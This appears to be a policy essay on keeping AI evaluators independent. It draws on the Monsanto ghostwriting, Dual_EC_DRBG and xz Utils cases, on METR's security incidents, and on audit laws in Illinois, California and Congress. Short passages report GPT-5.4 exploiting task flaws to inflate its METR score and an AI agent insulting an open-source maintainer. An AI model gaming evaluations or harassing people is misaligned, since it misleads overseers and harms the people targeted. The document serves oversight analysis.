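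In 2017, a lawsuit over claims that glyphosate had caused cancer led to the release of internal Monsanto emails. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee suggested producing a new paper cheaply by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety this way. In another email, reported by AFP, a Monsanto scientist asked whether the team who had worked on the review could have Roundup polo shirts as a reward.

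Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that Monsanto's employees did enough to count as authors. It points out that the review thanked Monsanto's scientists for their support. But readers could not tell from those thanks that the company's employees had drafted the text. Doctors and officials who trusted the review believed they were reading the judgment of three outsiders.

Kaurov and Oreskes found that the review was among the 0.1% most cited academic papers on glyphosate, and that the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its questionable origins. Public health agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, kept citing it without a caveat after the emails became public. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service had used it to answer a question about cancer, and described such reviews as the most credible and reliable sources. On Wikipedia, senior editors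 removed notes about the ghostwriting. Editors justified keeping the review as a source by pointing out that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it.

Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him directly until Kaurov and Oreskes did in July 2025. The journal then investigated for a month and retracted the review late that year. Van den Berg said it could have done so as early as 2017. For eight years, people could point to the journal's silence as a sign that the review was sound, although the editor had not considered whether it was.

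### Whether the review misled regulators

A citation does not prove that anyone relied on a paper. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2017), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that the ghostwriting would make no difference to its assessment even if the allegations were true. The 2000 review and another disputed review were two of about 700 references on the toxicity of glyphosate to mammals, and EFSA's experts had relied mainly on the original studies and their raw data. They also knew from the reviews that the authors had links to industry. The EU's chemicals agency said that the Monsanto papers had not affected its assessment either.

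Both agencies were defending their own work, but EFSA's explanation is plausible, because a regulator that reads the original studies depends less on anyone's summary. This protection is incomplete, since manufacturers also sponsor many of those studies. EFSA says that certified laboratories carry out the studies and that it rejected several because of deficiencies.

Smaller agencies, Wikipedia editors and farmers could not do this kind of checking, so the review probably influenced them more. Kaurov and Oreskes feared that the US Environmental Protection Agency would also become more dependent on published reviews if it lost much of its research staff, as the government planned in 2025.

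It is still uncertain whether the review's conclusion was wrong. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while regulators in Europe and the United States have judged it unlikely to cause cancer. The proven harm is that readers were misled about who wrote the review.

Some toxicologists think this is not enough to justify a retraction. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), a group of 66, object that the journal identified no scientific error. Van den Berg had criticised the review for leaving out several unpublished studies, but Borgert and colleagues say these belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not share them. They add that later reviewers who saw all the data reached similar conclusions.

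They are right that a ghostwritten conclusion can be true. But one of the later reviews they cite, led by Helmut Greim in 2015, listed a Monsanto employee as an author. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), the publisher is investigating that review and a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. A co-author of Greim's review stands by its integrity, and Kirkland denies that his was ghostwritten.

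Few of the people in this dispute are entirely neutral. Undark (2026) reports that Greim and Gori signed the editorial against the retraction and that Borgert has had Monsanto and Bayer as clients. On the other side, the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research, and Borgert and colleagues link that fund to litigation campaigns against industry. Counting the experts on each side is therefore a poor way to settle the dispute.

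### A random-number standard with a possible back door

EFSA had enough expertise to check the industry's summaries, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses CAISI, lacked the expertise to check a design from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects the US government's communications, but it also intercepts those of other countries.

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing several methods for generating them, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. This method used two fixed constants. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that let them predict the output and break much of the encryption that depended on it. Such a hidden weakness is called a back door.

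*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, explains how the method was accepted. NIST's staff concentrated on the methods they had contributed and understood best. While the standard was still being drafted, cryptographers warned them that the method might have a back door and that its output was not perfectly random. Correcting the randomness would have made the back door impractical to use. NIST instead added instructions for generating different constants, but it still recommended the original constants, and a company that wanted NIST to validate its product had to include those.

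NIST said it did not make bigger changes because the Defense Department was already using the method and because NIST thought a back door unlikely. Its staff had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They later acknowledged that they should have asked whether to approve a method that could contain one. Asking the first question meant that critics had to prove the NSA had done something wrong, which they could not do without the agency's secrets. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how such a back door would work, but they could not show that anyone had the secret number, and the method stayed in the standard.

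Trusting the NSA was reasonable. It employed many of the world's best cryptographers, and the law required NIST to consult it. In the 1970s, outsiders had suspected it of sabotaging part of an earlier encryption standard, but that part turned out to resist an attack that was not yet publicly known. However, the NSA had also pressed for shorter keys, which made the same standard easier to break. Expert advice can be excellent most of the time and still be impossible to check when it is biased.

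Many others then relied on NIST. More than 50 encryption modules it had validated contained Dual_EC_DRBG, and some versions of a widely used toolkit from the security company RSA used it by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

In September 2013, newspapers published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggesting that the agency had deliberately weakened encryption standards. Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, records that NIST advised the public that autumn to stop using the method. NIST later removed it from the standard. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that the method had a back door.

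Threatpost reported that Ron Rivest, a cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, thought that few users had probably been harmed but that the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable. People now had to question other standards NIST had developed with the NSA. People other than the designer of a weakness can also exploit it. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG, apparently to read customers' encrypted traffic.

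Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) attributes NIST's adoption of a weak cryptographic standard to a lack of expertise in some areas and too much trust in the NSA. Evaluators who depend on an AI developer to explain its own systems have a similar problem. Even if they have no reason to suspect the developer, they could ask whether they would be able to tell if its explanation was false.

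### Pressure on the maintainer of xz Utils

The people who targeted xz Utils had to build a reputation because, unlike the NSA, they did not already have one. xz Utils is free file-compression software included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone.

In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, which draws on the project's public emails, a person calling himself Jigar Kumar began complaining in April 2022 that Collin was too slow to accept improvements. In May, a Dennis Ens asked whether one part of the project was still maintained. Collin apologised the same day, writing that his resources were too limited and that Tan, who had been helping him privately, might have a bigger role in future.

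The complaints continued in June, when Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens sympathized but suggested that Collin hand over the project. By the end of the month, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Tan was eventually able to add code without anyone else's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

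Securelist treats Tan, Kumar and Ens as identities that worked together. Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, false accounts used to fake independent support, but nobody has established who controlled them. Nobody knows how much their complaints mattered, either. Collin needed help and Tan's work was good, so Collin might have promoted Tan without any pressure. The complaints probably made him feel that he owed users a quicker decision, and Tan was the obvious choice.

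In February 2024 Tan released a version of xz Utils with a hidden back door. The people who assemble Linux systems had relied on the project's maintainers for years, and some Linux projects included the new version in their test releases. The following month Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to xz. bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor* estimates that the back door could have exposed hundreds of millions of servers. But most of those servers had not yet installed the new version, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the back door to break in.

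A benchmark or testing tool with one overworked maintainer would be vulnerable to the same approach. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is safer because several paid staff maintain it, although METR's use of it would also make it a more rewarding target. Whoever was behind Tan spent more than two years on the operation. AI agents could make a long operation like this take much less human effort, since one person could use them to pose as dozens of helpful contributors and impatient users at once. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was less subtle. It publicly insulted a maintainer who had colleagues to support him, rather than offering help to someone working alone.

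### Attempts on METR's systems

An attacker can also break into an evaluator's computers without winning anyone's trust. In August 2026, METR described two security incidents from earlier that year.

In March, a METR researcher put an application for managing AI agents online from a personal cloud computer. A bug switched off the application's login page. An attacker found the site and asked one of the agents for the key that gave METR access to a developer's public models. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits.

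METR was slow to notice, partly because its tests regularly use huge amounts of computing. The developer had also given it the credits for free, so there was no spending limit and no bill to alert it.

In May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers searched its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their login details. They seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the most advanced models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a flaw in a public website that could have let outsiders read unpublished test data, including some sensitive model output. An independent security researcher found and reported it. The hackers had tried that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or saw any private data.

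METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. There is no sign that the attackers were interested in its judgments. But someone who was interested could learn a lot from unpublished results, such as which tests METR considered most important and which staff had doubts about a finding. An intruder who could change records, which the flaw in May did not allow, could alter the evidence before METR's staff saw it.

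### Operations that never came to light

Historians and investigators can study only the operations that somebody discovered. The table shows roughly how long that took for five of them.

| Operation | Began by | Exposed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar industry's review | 1965 | 2016 | Researchers reading letters in library archives |
| Whitecoat project | 1988 | 1998 | Minnesota's lawsuit |
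| Glyphosate review | 2000 | 2017 | A lawsuit over cancer |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | 2013 | A leak from the NSA |
| xz Utils | 2021 | 2024 | An engineer investigating slow logins |

The gatekeeper's own checks did not expose the operation in any of these cases. The median delay before exposure was ten years. If half of all such operations come to light within ten years, and the chance of discovery is the same every year, an operation against an AI evaluator that began three years ago would have a 19% chance of being public by now. If five had begun then, there would be a 35% chance that none was public yet. The lack of a proven case in AI is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

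Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true delay is probably longer because the table leaves out operations that are still secret. But public code and email archives let investigators reconstruct the xz operation within days, so an operation against an open-source benchmark might come to light sooner than one that depended on private conversations with an evaluator's staff.

How cases come to light also affects which kinds we know about. Krimsky (2018) lists lead, vinyl chloride, pharmaceuticals, asbestos and tobacco among the subjects of lawsuits that made companies' internal documents public. Alleged victims of these products could sue in American courts, where both sides must hand over relevant documents. John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist known for his studies of unreliable research, told AFP that ghostwritten papers are very hard to find without litigation. Companies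 that nobody sued may have behaved better, or their files may just have stayed closed. Lawsuits are also more likely to expose operations that people put in writing. If a sponsor had only hinted in conversation that a reviewer should treat sugar leniently, Kearns and her co-authors would have found no record of it.

It is less clear whether the known cases make influence look more effective than it is. Lawyers and historians have little reason to write about a scientist who refused a company's approach. Failed attempts do sometimes become public. Two weeks after Freund's discovery, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software projects, reported that it had refused strangers who pressed it to make them maintainers of one of its projects. But the foundation was looking for such approaches because of xz, and earlier refusals may have seemed too trivial to mention.

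The tobacco archives are large enough for a fairer test. Researchers could list every scientist whom a company's lawyers considered approaching, take a random sample, and find out how many agreed or refused and whether the two groups' later publications differed. Akselrad and Proctor's search tool could make this much quicker. It uses an AI model to read documents the researcher selects, and a separate program checks the model's quotations against the originals. The resulting success rate would apply to companies that kept good records and lost control of them, and other companies may have been more careful.

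## Current laws and standards for evaluator independence

The Harvard scientists who reviewed the evidence on sugar in 1967 broke no disclosure rule, because their journal had none. Some AI evaluators will soon face much stricter rules. In 2026 Illinois required the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits, California passed two laws on the organisations that do such audits, and Connecticut approved a small trial. Members of Congress have proposed a federal scheme, and voluntary standards exist in the EU and among evaluators themselves. Most of these measures restrict conflicts of interest, but Illinois and California still let developers choose their own evaluators.

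### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. From 2028, these developers must each hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in the safety of frontier models.

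Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The signed act may differ from this text in places.

That last rule bans the crudest form of payment, but the hope of repeat business can still influence auditors. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million from each annual audit and believes that an unfavourable report would cut its chance of reappointment from 90% to 50%. Such a report would cost the auditor an expected $400,000 in the following year alone, even though its contract complied with the law.

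The auditor has better access than most outside evaluators have had. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, confirms that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor's report must name the staff involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the evidence they reviewed.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must explain the removals as far as those concerns allow. Under the engrossed text, even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy. The text exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, but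 it gives officials no clear right to demand one. The audit provisions also don't expressly allow the auditor to tell readers whether a redaction matters, which METR was able to do when Anthropic removed evidence from its November report.

Each developer also writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, and the auditor checks only whether the developer has followed it. A developer could therefore get a good report from an honest auditor by writing a weak framework and complying with it, without influencing the auditor.

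### California's two laws and Connecticut's pilot

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organizations. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate them. The agency must consider whether an applicant depends on the companies it assesses for its operations or management, and whether it reaches its conclusions free from their control. A verification organization may accept payment at reasonable market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result.

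The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will send the state an annual report on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. But no company has to use an IVO, and the law does not require IVOs to publish their assessments.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for AI assessments, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final version, the agency consults working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies share an interest in lenient criteria, although their engineers know a great deal about testing models and rivals may be reluctant to let one another gain an advantage.

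SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits, because an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Kalkar and colleagues report a similar incentive in Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026. It lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot, they report, and companies verified by those IVOs can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. These incentives should lead to more assessments, but they also make a favourable assessment more valuable, which gives companies more reason to look for a lenient assessor.

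AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of what a model can do would probably not count. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and they may not assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in its subject as the company's employee during the previous 12 months.

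People working on an audit also may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the company while the audit lasts. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this ban, so auditors can start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends.

Registered auditors must report any gaps in the evidence or access they had, but they don't have to give this report to anyone except the company. Auditors may not punish employees who report misconduct to the state.

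### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal scheme, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model by the same amount of computing as the Illinois law.

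In the July version, the Commerce Department would license IVOs, and an IVO would assess each "very large" developer every six months. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the threshold for "very large" as revenue above $5 billion. IVOs would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, would monitor whether there were enough of them. BillTrack50 adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the act would override state laws imposing new auditing duties on AI developers. The act could therefore have ended Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

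Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Without binding standards, the outcome of an assessment would depend more on the evaluator's judgment, so there would be more to gain from influencing the evaluator. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the bill.

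### Voluntary standards

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this for a model if it is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed assessment, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 working days.

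The second exception addresses a real shortage of evaluators, but the developer runs the search and decides what terms to offer. If it offered too little time or access, good evaluators might not apply. The code calls for appropriate access but doesn't explain in detail what that means.

Evaluators have also tried to set their own standards. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. SecureBio says it meets the standard's requirement for sufficient access and resources by testing versions of a model as close as possible to the one the developer plans to release, with the same tools and settings. It has also published its own reports, including one on GPT-5.5, so readers do not have to rely on the developer's summary.

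A shared standard gives evaluators more bargaining power, since a developer cannot avoid their conditions by switching evaluators if they all insist on the same ones. But the Forum cannot make a developer hire its members, and Bak-Coleman has criticised gaps in the Forum's checks on employment and donors. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for individuals, taken from other 2025 guidance by Conrad Stosz, of the evaluation group Transluce, and colleagues. It would require people to withdraw from an evaluation if they or a close relative owned shares in the developer.

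### Assurance levels

Audits of very different depth can look alike to a reader. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes labelling them with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor verifies more of the evidence and examines the whole organisation. An audit at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company.

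The proposal treats level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. It recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Readers who defer to an evaluator cannot tell how much of an evaluation rests on the company's own information, and these labels could show them. METR's short review of Claude Mythos 5.1 and its 11-week study of Anthropic's research were very different exercises, but a headline could describe either as METR's verdict. However, the levels measure the strength of the evidence, not the auditor's impartiality. A biased auditor with excellent access could do great harm, because readers would see a high level and trust the result.

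*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes separate protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People would face a waiting period before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. It also calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

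It also recommends that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. This would matter a great deal under Illinois's annual audits. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a developer might release six between audits.

### A pooled fund, an arbitrator and a second opinion

A November 2026 proposal by Kalkar and colleagues would stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators. One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies and assign the work to IVOs. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help govern the fund.

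To bid for an assessment, an IVO would submit a plan setting out the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needed. A committee would reject any bidder without the necessary expertise or security before comparing prices. If several bidders qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, and an IVO would earn no more for finding faults than for finding none.

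An arbitration authority would make binding decisions in disputes over access. A company that refused a request would have to offer an alternative, such as different data that answered the same question. If the company still did not provide the evidence, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. This removes an incentive to withhold information, because withholding it could not get the company a pass.

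If a company disputed a finding, a panel of IVOs that had not worked on the original evaluation would examine it. Kalkar and colleagues adapted this idea from British financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for an independent expert's review. The fund would keep a reserve for these panels and for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The oversight body would also review a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that attracted credible complaints.

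Random reviews could deter an evaluator from slanting its reports even if reviewers often missed the slant. Suppose the oversight body reviews one report in five and detects half of the slanted ones it reviews. An evaluator would then have a 10% chance of being caught if it slanted one report and about a 65% chance if it slanted ten. Dispute panels alone would deter much less, because no company would dispute a finding that was too favorable to it.

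The table compares this proposal with the main existing instruments. It leaves out Connecticut's pilot, which is small, and the FRONTIER Act, whose terms are still changing.

| Instrument | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can redact | Second evaluator checks | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, but not by result | Developer | Not required | Not required |
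| California SB 813 | Company, if it wants an assessment | Company may pay, but not by result | No duty to publish assessments | Not required | Not required |
| California AB 1405 | Company | Company may pay a reasonable fee | No duty to publish audits | Not required | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Not specified | Developer, in the summaries it publishes | Not required | Not required |
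| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | Fund administrator | Companies, through a compulsory fund | Full report to the oversight body, and a public statement of the result and its limits | For disputed findings, plus random reviews by the oversight body | One of two ways to share out work |

The proposal is the closest of these to the arrangement that reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat, though it would use a committee instead of a lottery to choose evaluators. A committee can match an evaluator's skills to the task, but a developer could try to influence such a small group. Drawing lots among the bidders who met the technical requirements would leave the committee less to decide.

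Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary bodies do not exist. They cite the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a working precedent, since it supervises auditors and collects compulsory fees from the companies those auditors examine. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the removal of posts, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. Kalkar and colleagues also have something to gain from their proposal, since several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and might apply to the fund for work.

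### When the evaluated company advises on the method

Even an evaluator that the developer neither chose nor pays could use methods that suit the developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outside evaluators on how to test models and is meant to influence national and international standards.

Much of the advice is good. OpenAI recommends that every report state what claim the test was meant to support, how much computing power the model could use and how the evaluator looked for misleading results. In one example it gives, GPT-5.4's first results in METR's tests implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but METR's reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

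The playbook focuses on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. A poor harness can make a model seem less capable than it is, so the developer's knowledge is valuable. OpenAI asks evaluators to test its models at least once with Codex, its own coding agent, but they may also use a stronger harness. When AISI attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used Codex to build a more effective attack.

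Comparisons between companies are a greater concern. OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex as an example of a harness that evaluators could use for every developer's models. OpenAI's models may well work better with OpenAI's software than rival models do, but a reader would see only that evaluators tested every model under the same conditions.

OpenAI also warns that giving an attacker too small a budget can hide a weakness in a model's safeguards, while too large a budget can exaggerate it. Both warnings are correct, but a company that helps set the budget can emphasise whichever one favours its product, and the evaluator may find either convincing.

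Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, objects more generally to companies controlling the methods. In a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, she criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Under the playbook, outsiders still run the tests. But it doesn't discuss who should choose or pay the evaluator, or who may edit the report, so a standard based on it alone would leave out the main safeguards of independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has likewise drawn its guidance on outside assessments from its own members' practices.

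An evaluator who ignores the companies might badly underestimate a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria, and give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. Evaluators could also publish the advice they received from the developer and say which parts they followed. Readers could then see whether a developer's suggestions always lowered the apparent risk.

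### Too few evaluators

The most common practical objection to these schemes is that there aren't enough qualified evaluators. If a law required assessments every six months and barred evaluators from returning to the same developer within two years, each developer would need four qualified evaluators, or eight if a second one had to check every assessment. Either number is more than the three outside groups that tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability. If the law only barred evaluators from leading two assessments in a row, each developer would need two, and the FDA's experience with inspectors gives some reason to think that taking turns helps.

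Strict conflict-of-interest rules further reduce the supply of evaluators, because many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a company that builds them. California's 12-month rule is fairly mild, since it covers only people who had a significant role in the subject of the audit. California also lets licensed accountants meet the independence requirements by following their profession's rules. That could bring accounting firms into the market, though few accountants know how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting specialists form consortia, with one organisation responsible for the result, and using part of the fund to train new evaluators.

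Audit quality could suffer if governments create demand for audits faster than evaluators can learn the work. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett, testifying for the California Chamber of Commerce, called AB 1405 "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors. She warned that a registry would encourage inconsistent audits. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for those audits, but its concern was reasonable. The law's sponsor accepted an amendment requiring auditors to document their claims about how well their methods work. The state must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, though customers may still treat it as one.

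### Security risks from wider access

Wider access also makes leaks more likely. To limit them, Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on company premises. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check each IVO's security and withdraw the status of any IVO that mishandles secrets.

Tight restrictions also make an audit harder to check later. Illinois allows a developer to stop its auditor from keeping documents, while California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. An auditor without notes or documents would struggle to defend an unwelcome finding, and nobody could easily show that a favourable one was wrong. A sealed archive on the developer's premises could protect confidential material and preserve the evidence, if a government body held the key and the developer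 could not alter the contents.

### Licensing and the next set of gatekeepers

Licensing could make oversight depend on even fewer evaluators. A licence shows officials, insurers and courts whose judgment they can accept, so they may pay less attention to unlicensed evaluators. Connecticut's pilot will have at most five IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues would license each organisation only for particular kinds of work, which is sensible, but some kinds might then have only one or two licensed evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a single nonprofit to supervise all the auditors, and a developer that influenced it could change the standards for every audit.

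Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, argues that the July version of the FRONTIER Act avoided this danger by licensing competing organisations and letting the government revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Revocation is a useful threat while other evaluators can take over. But if one IVO carried out half of all assessments, revoking its licence would leave many developers unable to comply with the law, and the IVO would know this. Competition also helps only if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator, as the vehicle inspections in New York and Chile suggest.

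Open registration, as in AB 1405, puts no limit on the number of auditors, but it offers less assurance of their quality. A licensing scheme could reduce the risk of concentration by letting people without a licence check the work of those with one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith safety research that follows accepted practice. An academic who suspected that a licensed IVO had missed something could then test the public version of the model without fearing a lawsuit, but would not have access to the version or internal records that the IVO had seen.
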